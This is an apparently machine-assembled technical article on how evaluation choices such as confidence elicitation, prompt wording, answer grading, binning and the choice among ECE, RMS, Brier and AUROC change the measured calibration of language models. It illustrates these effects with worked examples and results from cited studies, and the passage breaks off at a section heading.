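# How evaluation choices change the measured calibration of language models

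## What a calibration score measures and the steps that produce it

A language model is well calibrated if its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right, and 30% should be right of those it gives with 30% confidence. Calibration is a property of a set of answers rather than a single answer, and it differs from accuracy. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

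People want calibrated models because they often cannot check an answer themselves. A program that sends a question to a human reviewer whenever the model's confidence falls below 60% works as intended only if answers given with 60% confidence are correct about 60% of the time. Yet developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration results in none. Anyone who wants a figure for those models has to rely on third-party evaluations, which use different methods.

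Evaluators' choices make up the evaluation pipeline, which includes every step from the question put to the model to the published number, apart from the model itself. Two groups can run the same model on the same questions and publish different calibration errors even if neither made a mistake. Measuring how large these differences are compared with the differences between models requires some definitions.

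Most of the vocabulary of calibration is older than today's models. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that image classifiers had become more accurate but worse calibrated. On one set of images, a 5-layer network of an older design had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network made fewer errors but was much too confident. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but badly calibrated after further training on human feedback, although a single adjustment to the spread of the probabilities largely corrected this. Neither result describes a current system, but the method of measurement has lasted, as has an early sign in the 2022 paper that the format of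 a question changes the measured calibration.

### Where the confidence comes from

A calibration score requires a confidence value and a mark of right or wrong for each answer. For example, if a model answers "Canberra" to the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the evaluator marks the answer right and gets a confidence value for it. Getting the confidence value is called elicitation, and there are three common sources for the value.

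The simplest confidence measure is verbalized confidence, a probability or percentage that the evaluator asks the model to include in its answer. If the model writes "Canberra, 85%", the evaluator records a confidence of 0.85. This works with any system that produces text, including commercial ones that return only text. However, the values tend to cluster. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and its contemporaries and found that the models mostly wrote figures between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five.

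Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) as it produces text. If a question offers lettered options and the model assigns a probability of 0.72 to the letter in front of Canberra, the token confidence is 0.72. For longer answers, the evaluator needs a rule for combining the probabilities of several tokens. If the model splits "Canberra" into two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the token confidence is 0.36 when the evaluator multiplies them and 0.60 when the evaluator takes their geometric mean, which is used so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. Another variant, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "A" when the evaluator shows it a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.

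For sampled confidence the evaluator asks the same question many times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and counts. If seven replies out of ten are "Canberra" and three are "Sydney", the sampled confidence in Canberra is 0.7. With $M$ replies $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_M$ and a chosen answer $a$, the formula that Xiong and colleagues give is

$$C(a)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\{\hat a_i=a\},$$

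where the indicator is 1 if the reply agrees with the chosen answer and 0 if not. Somebody has to decide what counts as agreement. A plain comparison of text would treat "Canberra" and "Canberra, ACT" as rivals. For numerical ratings, where exact repeats are rarer, *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) counts the share of replies that fall within one window of nearby values.

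It would be convenient if these were three readings of one underlying quantity. The evidence is against it. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, measured four OpenAI models twice on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. By stated confidence, every model claimed more than it delivered. By the frequency of the commonest answer over 100 repeats, one of the same models, o1-preview, came out with frequency and accuracy roughly equal. A reader of the first graph would call o1-preview overconfident and a reader of the second would call it well calibrated. (The graphs also divide the answers into groups differently, so elicitation is not quite the only thing that changed.)

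Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, computed several confidence signals on the same transcripts before and after a follow-up message from the user. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, one such message lowered the calibration error of verbalized confidence, raised that of a token confidence, and left that of P(True) unchanged. Tran concludes that the signals cannot all be estimates of a single confidence, which seems right for that model at least. A claim that a model is well calibrated is therefore incomplete without the source of the confidence scores. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), for example, finds that base models, meaning models before instruction training, are remarkably well calibrated on open-ended questions, but limits this finding to a sampling-based notion of calibration.

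### From the question to a list of marks

The pipeline begins with the question prompt, and editing the prompt can change measured calibration even though the model stays the same. Kadavath and colleagues got good calibration when the prompt listed lettered options and the model only had to write a letter. Calibration was poorer when the model had to write out the whole option for the same kind of question. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" also made calibration worse, and putting five solved examples before the question made it better.

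The evaluator next asks the model for its confidence, in the same prompt as the question or in a follow-up message. Xiong and colleagues also tried a separate chat in which the model rates an answer without seeing the conversation that produced it. Some requests in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) ask for a probability and others for a "confidence", on scales that run to 1, 10 or 100%. An evaluator who uses token or sampled confidence doesn't write such a request but must make similar decisions, such as what text to put before the answer or how many replies to collect.

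The model's output is text, so a program called a parser has to extract an answer and a confidence value from it. The parser in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) recognizes "75%", "0.75" and "75 out of 100", and returns nothing if it finds no well-formed value. The parse rate is the share of outputs from which a value can be read. Evaluators must also choose how to treat the remaining outputs. Karmakar and Chatterjee exclude them from the calibration figure and publish the parse rate next to it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests 15 commercial models on four-option questions, instead counts an unreadable reply or a refusal as a randomly chosen option at 25% confidence. The paper's reason is that excluding refusals would make the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better than they are.

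After extraction, the evaluation applies a correctness rule to mark each answer right or wrong. If the reference answer is "George Washington" and the model wrote "Washington", an exact-match rule rejects the answer, while a containment rule accepts it because it only requires one text to contain the other. Wei and colleagues had a language model apply their rule, which included a third grade for questions the evaluated model did not attempt. A language model used this way is called a judge, and judges make errors. The choice of rule affects measured calibration because it changes the accuracy that the confidence values are compared with, while the values themselves stay the same.

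To compute a calibration error, evaluators usually first group answers into bins of similar confidence, because a single answer is either right or wrong and only a group has an accuracy. Guo and colleagues divided the confidence scale from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width. Kadavath and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence and divided them into ten bins with equal numbers of answers. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, put 100 predictions in each bin.

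Grouping answers differently by confidence can change the calibration error even when the answers and their marks stay the same. In an invented example, 50 answers each have a confidence of 0.72 and 41 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.82. Another 50 each have a confidence of 0.78 and 34 are right, an accuracy of 0.68. With ten equal intervals, all 100 answers fall in the group from 0.7 to 0.8, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the error is zero. With twenty intervals, the two sets fall in separate groups, each with a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy, so the error is 0.10.

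### Four summary statistics

Write $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. There are $N$ answers in $M$ groups; group $m$ holds $n_m$ of them, with average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_m$ and accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_m$. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

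An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average. ECE uses absolute differences, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. To show the direction, ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report the average of $p_i-y_i$, which is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. The ECE estimate depends on the grouping and is biased in small samples.

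RMS calibration error squares each gap, averages, and takes the root:

$$\mathrm{RMS}=\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr)^2}.$$

Squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight. If half the answers have no gap and the other half have a gap of 0.20, the ECE is 0.10 and the RMS error is about 0.14. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) notes that the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE when both are computed on the same groups. A difference between one paper's RMS error and another paper's ECE may therefore come only from the formulas, not from the models.

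ECE and RMS error share a larger gap in coverage: neither depends on whether right answers carry higher confidence than wrong ones. The model that always says 70% and is right 70% of the time scores a perfect zero on both. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue for calibration with the example of two models that are each right 90% of the time, where the better one flags its mistakes. Calibration alone does not deliver that, since a model that says 90% every time would pass. The statistic for flagging mistakes is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $p^{+}$ for the confidence in the right answer and $p^{-}$ for that in the wrong one,

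$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(p^{+}>p^{-})+\tfrac12\Pr(p^{+}=p^{-}).$$

The second term counts a tie as one half, the convention stated in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the level of confidence. A model that attaches 0.99 to all its right answers and 0.98 to all its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1. If it is right half the time, its ECE is 0.485, because its average confidence is 0.985 and its accuracy is 0.5. Any correction that keeps the answers in the same order can therefore improve ECE without changing AUROC. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) makes this point about temperature scaling, a standard one-parameter correction.

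The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right on each question. ECE lacks this property, because a model can bring it to zero by always stating its overall accuracy. But the Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone. *AugMix* decomposes it into the squared RMS calibration error plus the average of $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy at each level of confidence. For the model that always says 70% and is right 70% of the time, the calibration part is 0 and the Brier score is still $0.7\times0.3=0.21$. Someone who sees only 0.21 cannot tell whether the confidence was off or the questions were hard to separate into known and unknown.

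The choice of statistic also changes the effect of earlier steps. Random guesses at four options, labelled 25%, have a Brier score of 0.1875, so the *ConfidenceBench* rule for refusals penalizes a model whose score would otherwise be lower. Under ECE, the same rule would dilute the error from the model's other answers, because the guesses are perfectly calibrated on average, and a model that refused often would benefit.

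### Pipeline effect and model effect

Suppose Model A gives 100 answers, all at 80% confidence. A lenient grader marks 75 of them correct, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05. A strict grader marks 60 of the same answers correct, so the ECE is 0.20. Model B also gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, and the lenient grader marks 70 of them correct, for an ECE of 0.10.

The pipeline effect is the change in a metric when one pipeline step changes and the model and questions stay the same. It is 0.15 for Model A in this example. The model effect is the difference in a metric between models measured with the same pipeline, which is 0.05 under the lenient grader. Changing the grader therefore changes the score three times as much as changing the model. Someone who read that Model A has an ECE of 0.20 and Model B one of 0.10, in two papers with different graders, would conclude that B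 is better calibrated, even though A has the lower ECE when the lenient grader is used for both.

Suppose the strict grader accepts 65 of Model B's answers, perhaps because Model B tends to write names in full where Model A shortens them.

| | Lenient grader | Strict grader | Pipeline effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75 right, ECE 0.05 | 60 right, ECE 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Model B | 70 right, ECE 0.10 | 65 right, ECE 0.15 | 0.05 |
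| Model effect (B minus A) | 0.05 | −0.05 | |

Changing the grader now worsens Model A's result by 0.15 and Model B's by only 0.05. That difference of 0.10 is an interaction, meaning that the pipeline effect depends on the model or, equally, that the model effect depends on the pipeline. This interaction is large enough to cause a rank reversal, a change in which of two models or methods looks better when the pipeline changes. Model A is better calibrated under the lenient grader, and Model B is better calibrated under the strict one. The Brier scores also reverse, with Model A at 0.19 and Model B at 0.22 under the lenient grader, and 0.28 and 0.25 under the strict one. AUROC is 0.5 in all four cells because every answer is tied with every other.

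A large pipeline effect can leave a ranking unchanged. If the strict grader had accepted 55 of Model B's answers, both models would have lost 0.15 and Model A would have stayed ahead. The choice of grader would then be irrelevant to someone choosing between the two models, but it would still matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether 80% can be taken at face value, or who compares figures across papers. A strict grader can also lower ECE. If Model A had stated 60% instead of 80%, the strict grader would have reduced its ECE from 0.15 to zero.

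A weakness of comparing the two effects is that the result depends on which models and pipelines are included. *ConfidenceBench* measured all its models with one pipeline. The model effect is 0.264 between Claude Opus 4.6, with a Brier score of 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 0.367. It is zero to three decimals between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which also scored 0.103. An author could therefore make models look important or unimportant by choosing the pair, and could do the same with pipelines. For example, a faulty parser that read "0.8" as 0.8% would raise Model A's ECE under the lenient grader from 0.05 to about 0.74, but this large pipeline effect would show little except that the parser is broken.

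It is sensible to consider only pipelines that a competent evaluator might have chosen. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models as raters, borrows generalizability theory from educational testing to study how far a score obtained under one set of conditions carries over to others that the researcher considers equally acceptable. The theory divides the variation in scores into parts for each condition, such as prompt, model and run, and for each interaction between them. Repeating a run does not measure the pipeline effect, because the same prompt pushes every repetition in the same direction. The repetitions can agree closely and still all differ from what another reasonable prompt would have given. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Averaging within one design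 reduces the noise from the particular questions, rewordings and repetitions, but not the contribution of the scoring method. An evaluator who has not averaged over several methods should report how much the result changes with the method.

A result for one task may not hold for another. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studied quality scores rather than calibration, tested whether rewording the judges' instructions changed the ranking of models. Rank positions changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between prompts when the judges marked answers to SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, as correct or incorrect, but they never changed on MTBench dialogues.

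## How the confidence question is worded: OpenAI's o3 on school mathematics

GSM8k is a collection of short word problems in school mathematics. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, solve nearly all of them. A model that is right 97% of the time has almost no room for overconfidence, so a large calibration error on GSM8k has to come mostly from confidence that is too low. In April 2025 Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and publishes model rankings, tested o3 on these problems after it had shown an unusually low calibration error on a much harder exam. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether o3 simply stated low confidence on everything.

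Han and colleagues had four models answer problems from the training set of GSM8k, which is larger than the test set. The prompt asked for an explanation of the answer, the exact answer, and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. One of the four models, o3-mini, also extracted and judged all the answers. The researchers measured calibration with RMS calibration error. When they read o3's outputs, they saw no pattern in which questions received low confidence scores, so they ran the problems again after adding "and explanation for your confidence score" to the line that requested the explanation.

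| Model | Accuracy, first prompt | Confidence | RMS error | Accuracy, with added request | Confidence | RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 84% | 24% | 96.9% | 90% | 9% |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 99% | 3% | 96.9% | 99% | 3% |
| o3-mini | 96.2% | 100% | 4% | 96.3% | 100% | 4% |
| o1 | 96.4% | 100% | 4% | 93.3% | 100% | 4% |

Adding a request for o3 to explain its confidence largely eliminated its confidence scores between 0% and 50%, raised its average confidence by 6 points, and reduced its calibration error by 15 points, with almost no change in accuracy. o3 still gave no explanation of its confidence, and nobody has explained why the request had this effect.

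The error fell by more than the average confidence rose because RMS error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps extra weight. Under the first prompt, o3's average confidence was about 13 points below its accuracy. If every group of answers had had that same gap, the RMS error would have been about 13%, not 24%, so some groups must have had far larger gaps. Removing the very low confidence scores removed the gaps that added most to the error. Assuming o3 was underconfident at every confidence level, the ECE would have been roughly 13% for the first run and 7% for the second.

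Under the first prompt, the gap between o3 and the other three models (the model effect) was 20 or 21 points. Adding the request changed o3's result by 15 points (the pipeline effect), about three quarters of that gap, and reduced the gap to 5 or 6 points. Measured by ECE, the prompt effect would have been about 6 points and the model effect about 10. o3 came last under both prompts, and the request had no effect on the other three models, but it changed the estimate of how badly o3 understates its confidence.

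The experiment is small, comparing two prompts without repeated runs, and one row of the published results cannot be right. A model that always states 100% confidence has a calibration error equal to its error rate, so o1, with a listed accuracy of 93.3%, should have a calibration error of about 7%, not 4%. The 93.3% may be a misprint for 96.3%, which would fit both the 4% calibration error and Han and colleagues' statement that the new prompt did not affect any model's accuracy. The figures for o3 don't have this problem, and the trends were similar on GSM1k, another set of problems of the same kind.

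### One guess or four, one message or two

Evaluators had already seen effects of this size with models now long out of use. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five chat models on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions. In the one-stage version of their prompt, the model wrote its guess and a probability together. In the two-stage version, it wrote only the guess, then gave the probability in reply to a follow-up message. For GPT-3.5-turbo, splitting the request raised the ECE from 0.068 to 0.131 on TriviaQA, from 0.234 to 0.340 on SciQ, and from 0.389 to 0.431 on TruthfulQA.

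Tian and colleagues also asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and scored only the guess with the highest probability. The idea came from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering how they might be wrong. These are the ECE values for the one-stage prompt:

| Model | SciQ, one guess | SciQ, four guesses | TriviaQA, one guess | TriviaQA, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
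| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.234 | 0.065 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| GPT-4 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Claude 1 | 0.265 | 0.151 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 2 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.071 | 0.069 |

On SciQ, asking for four guesses instead of one lowered every model's error by at least 0.091. The best and worst models were 0.069 apart with the one-guess prompt, so the prompt mattered more than the model. The prompt also changed the ranking, moving Llama 2 from the lowest error of the five to the second highest. On TriviaQA the model mattered more, with differences of up to 0.048 between models and at most 0.026 between prompts. Error rose for two of the five models with four guesses. The models were already fairly well calibrated on TriviaQA, so a prompt that mainly lowers confidence had little overconfidence to remove.

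Much of the gain on SciQ came from a change in the general level of confidence. Tian and colleagues also applied temperature scaling, the one-parameter correction, fitted on a fifth of the data. For GPT-3.5-turbo, this cut the difference in ECE between asking for one guess and asking for four from 0.169 to 0.033, so an evaluator who recalibrates the scores anyway would have gained little from the longer prompt. After the same correction, the two-stage request still had an ECE of 0.203 on SciQ, against 0.084 for the one-stage request, so prompts can do more than move all the scores up or down.

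Xiong and colleagues compared five wordings, on eight sets of questions that included GSM8k. Besides a plain request and a request for several guesses, they tried asking the model to reason step by step, asking it to assess the answer in a separate chat, and asking for a confidence at every step of the solution. For the last of these they multiplied the step values:

$$C_{\text{multi-step}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}C_i.$$

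Multiplying five steps at 95% confidence gives 77%, and multiplying ten gives 60%. The formula therefore lowers confidence as a solution gets longer, whether or not there is any reason to doubt the solution. That may help an overconfident model, and in 2023 the models were strongly overconfident on GSM8k. It would probably have made o3's calibration worse, because o3 was underconfident on the same kind of problem. Xiong and colleagues found that suitable prompts could cut ECE considerably, but that the benefit shrank as models became more capable and no strategy was consistently best. Separating right answers from wrong ones remained difficult even where ECE improved.

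### The range of numbers on offer

Most prompts that ask a model for its confidence ask for a number from 0 to 100. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested whether the range matters, using six models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, the 1,319 test problems of GSM8k, and TruthfulQA. They changed only the range in the prompt. The lowest number always meant no confidence and the highest absolute certainty. To compare ranges, they subtracted the lower limit from each value and divided by the width, so 15 on a scale from 0 to 20 counted as 0.75.

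On the usual scale, the models used few of the 101 numbers. GPT-5.2 gave 42% of its answers a confidence of 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a confidence of 100. Gemini was correct on 79% of the answers it rated 100. The table gives each model's ECE, averaged over the three sets, for four of the ranges.

| Model | 0 to 5 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 100 | 60 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
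| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

Here, ECE depended more on the model than on the scale. Switching from 0–100 to 0–20 lowered each model's ECE by 0.02 to 0.04, while the best and worst models were 0.09 apart on the 0–100 scale and 0.10 apart on the 0–20 scale. The order of the models hardly changed. The range from 60 to 100 had a larger effect and doubled GPT-5.2's ECE, but it is a stress test that few evaluators would choose. On that range, a model that still writes 90, as it would on the 0–100 scale, gets a converted confidence of 0.75, because 90 is three quarters of the way from 60 to 100.

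Dai and Wang recommend the 0–20 scale, but the ECE evidence for it is weaker than their main results suggest, because the improvement depends on how the evaluator groups the answers. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 reduced ECE from 0.082 to 0.054 with ten groups of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with ten groups containing equal numbers of answers. Llama 4 Maverick shows the same pattern, with ECE falling from 0.115 to 0.082 under the first grouping and from 0.078 to 0.075 under the second. For these two models, most of the apparent benefit comes from where a few confidence values that the models give often fall relative to the group boundaries. Dai and Wang also argue that confidence separates right from wrong answers somewhat better on the 0–20 scale, and this argument does not depend on ECE.

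The accuracies also seem too low. GPT-5.2 solved 78% of the GSM8k problems in this study and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75%, whereas the older o1 solved 96% in Scale AI's first run. A fault in extracting or marking the answers seems likelier than newer leading models performing this poorly. Such a fault would count correct answers as wrong and so inflate the ECE of any overconfident model. It should affect comparisons between scales less than the absolute ECE values, since task accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across the five scales that start at zero.

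A confidence scale can also consist of words. In one version of Tian and colleagues' prompt, the model picked a phrase from a list that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". The evaluator then has to convert the phrases into numbers. Tian and colleagues tried two sets of values, one from a survey of 123 people and one from the measured accuracy of answers given with each phrase on separate questions. For GPT-3.5-turbo on SciQ, changing only the conversion lowered the ECE from 0.166 with the survey values to 0.064 with the measured values.

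### Free answers and listed options

The form of the question that accompanies a request for confidence can have the largest effect on measured calibration. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, gave nine models the same factual questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form. The multiple-choice version offered the right answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini, which also judged the models' answers. The questions came from SimpleQA, which is hard for models without web search, from TriviaQA, and from FaVIQ, which is of intermediate difficulty.

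On SimpleQA, listing the options lowered every model's ECE by between 0.35 and 0.52. For comparison, the gap between the best and worst of the nine models was 0.36 when no options were listed. GPT-4o's ECE fell from a very poor 0.450 to a very good 0.037.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the options made GPT-4o much better at judging its own knowledge. Its accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, since recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it and a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. An overconfident model whose stated confidence stays put gets a lower ECE as soon as more of its answers are right. The published figures allow a rough check. ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy:

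$$\mathrm{ECE}\ \ge\ |\bar p-\bar y|,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average confidence and $\bar y$ the accuracy. With options, GPT-4o's average confidence therefore lay between about 70% and 77%. With free answers it was about 80%, if the model was overconfident at every level. Confidence thus fell by perhaps 3 to 10 points while accuracy rose by 38, and the rise in accuracy accounts for most of the improvement.

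On TriviaQA, the effect was smaller. Seven models improved, but GPT-4-turbo's ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.048 and GPT-4o's from 0.071 to 0.083. The ranking changed substantially, with GPT-4o dropping from third to sixth and QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, rising from seventh to second.

Chhikara suggests that the options inflated the confidence of the two GPT-4 models on questions that were already easy. That cannot fully explain GPT-4o's ECE, because the model was right 95.6% of the time with options. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence can contribute at most 0.044 to the ECE, and the remaining 0.039 or more must come from answers on which the model was underconfident. The same limit applies to o3 on GSM8k, which is why evaluators should publish average confidence next to ECE.

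Whether this counts as a pipeline effect depends partly on how the term is defined. Both forms ask about the same facts, but choosing an answer and recalling one are different tasks. The comparison does show that if one model's calibration error comes from a multiple-choice test and another's from free answers, the difference cannot be attributed to the models.

### Evidence that rewording changes little

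Several findings suggest otherwise. The most relevant to o3 is from *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, in which Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) on five sets of questions. They used four wordings that had worked on earlier models: a plain request, a request to think step by step, a request for a confidence at each step, and a request for five guesses. They conclude that prompt engineering is significantly less effective with reasoning models than with others.

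That is plausible, because a model that already reasons before it answers gains little from being told to. It also agrees with three of the four rows in Scale AI's results, including the one for o3-mini, the only model that Mei and colleagues also tested. The exception is the row for o3.

A follow-up step in their own work is a further exception. They gave a model the earlier reasoning and asked how confident it was in the answer, in some versions also telling it to look for flaws. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So the way the question was asked still affected the calibration of reasoning models, at least when it added a new task rather than just new wording.

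Kale (2026), in *Look It Up*, compared two nearly identical phrasings. One asked the model to rate its confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and the other asked it to accompany the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. On 100 factual questions, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With web search on, it was 0.84 and 0.86. Kale takes this as a sign that the confidence signal is reasonably stable.

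For the order of the answers, that is fair. Questions that received high confidence under one phrasing mostly received it under the other. (How much of the remaining disagreement is due to the phrasing is uncertain, since there is no figure for asking the same way twice.) But a correlation carries no information about the level of the scores, and calibration depends on the level. Suppose a new wording changes every confidence value $p_i$ to

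$$p_i'=a+b\,p_i,\qquad b>0.$$

The correlation between old and new values is exactly 1, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. For example, if three equally large groups of answers have confidence 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and each group's accuracy equals its confidence, the ECE is zero. If another wording adds 0.15 to every confidence value and accuracy stays the same, the ECE rises to 0.15, but the correlation is still 1 and the AUROC is unchanged. Kale gives the correlations but no average confidence or ECE for each phrasing, so the check does not show whether the calibration error changed.

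Correlation is an even worse guide to stability when confidence barely varies. The models o1 and o3-mini gave 100% confidence for nearly every GSM8k problem. If all the values are identical, the correlation is undefined, even though the scores are completely stable.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* tests more wordings on more models, eleven in all, and uses a measure that responds to the level of confidence. For each question, it takes the standard deviation of the confidence values across wordings, then averages this over the questions and subtracts the result from 1. Verbalized confidence scored 0.986 across ten wordings that changed only the instruction to answer, and 0.913 across seven that changed the request for confidence itself. These scores correspond to typical spreads of 1.4 and 8.7 percentage points. The seven wordings included changes of scale, changes of a single word, and two lists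 of verbal expressions. The verbal lists caused more disagreement than the other changes, and larger models were steadier than smaller ones.

A spread of 1.4 points is small, and it is good evidence that rephrasing "answer the question" as "provide an answer" has little effect on stated confidence. A spread of nearly 9 points is as large as the gap between the best and worst models in Dai and Wang's comparison. The ECE may change by less than that, because random variation on individual questions partly cancels out within a group, while a shift in one direction does not.

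The robustness score can also be high when calibration has changed a great deal. With two wordings, the standard deviation for a question is half the difference between its two confidence values. o3's average confidence rose by 6 points between Scale AI's two prompts. If confidence didn't fall on any question, the average standard deviation was 3 points and o3 would have scored about 0.97 for robustness, even though its calibration error fell from 24% to 9%.

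## One answer, several token probabilities: the Seoul National University experiment

Rewording a request for confidence may also change the model's answers, making it hard to tell what changed the calibration error. Kim and Kang, at Seoul National University, avoided this problem by collecting each model's answers and stated confidence once, marking the answers right or wrong, and then changing only how they measured token confidence.

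The Seoul National University researchers tested five open-weight, instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four MMLU subjects, and the models wrote short answers without seeing any options. The five models and four question sets gave 20 settings, each with 734 to 1,155 questions. The researchers used the prompt that Tian and colleagues had used to get a guess and a probability in a single reply, and they graded the answers with a containment rule.

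For an answer with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_n$ that follows some text $x$, the token confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$c_{\text{tok}}(a\mid x)=\Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\Bigr)^{1/n}.$$

At this stage, the evaluator gives the model the text $x$ followed by the finished answer and records the probability of each token, without having the model generate anything. The answer stays the same, but the evaluator has to choose $x$.

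### Three contexts for "Canberra"

Suppose a model answered the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra" and a probability of 0.85. Kim and Kang would read the probability of "Canberra" in three contexts:

| Context | Message to the model | Text in the reply before "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Bare context | The question, followed by "Answer:" | None |
| "Answer:" slot | The question alone | "Answer:" |
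| "Guess:" slot | The question, with the request for a guess and a probability | "Guess:" |

The model originally wrote "Canberra" in the "Guess:" slot. In the other two contexts, the score describes an answer that the model might not have given there. These are the averages over the 20 settings:

| Confidence value | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 |
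| Token, "Answer:" slot | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token, "Guess:" slot | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The main outcome in the study is the gap between the two kinds of confidence. For a metric $M$, it is

$$g=M(c_{\text{verb}},y)-M(c_{\text{tok}},y).$$

Switching from the bare context to the "Guess:" slot changed this gap by an average of 0.287 in ECE and 0.189 in AUROC. In the bare context, the gap's average size was 0.304 in ECE and 0.145 in AUROC. The stated confidence and the marks stayed the same, so all of the change comes from the token confidence. The pipeline effect on the ECE of token confidence is therefore also 0.287.

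The switch changed which kind of confidence looked better in 8 of the 20 settings under ECE and in 8 under AUROC, counting only settings where the 95% intervals for both gaps exclude zero. Under AUROC, the order also reversed in five more settings, but with less certainty.

In all 20 settings, token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in the "Guess:" slot than in the bare context, an improvement that rescaling the scores could not produce. Token confidence was only slightly better than chance in the bare context, but it overtook verbalized confidence in the "Guess:" slot.

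### The same ECE from opposite errors

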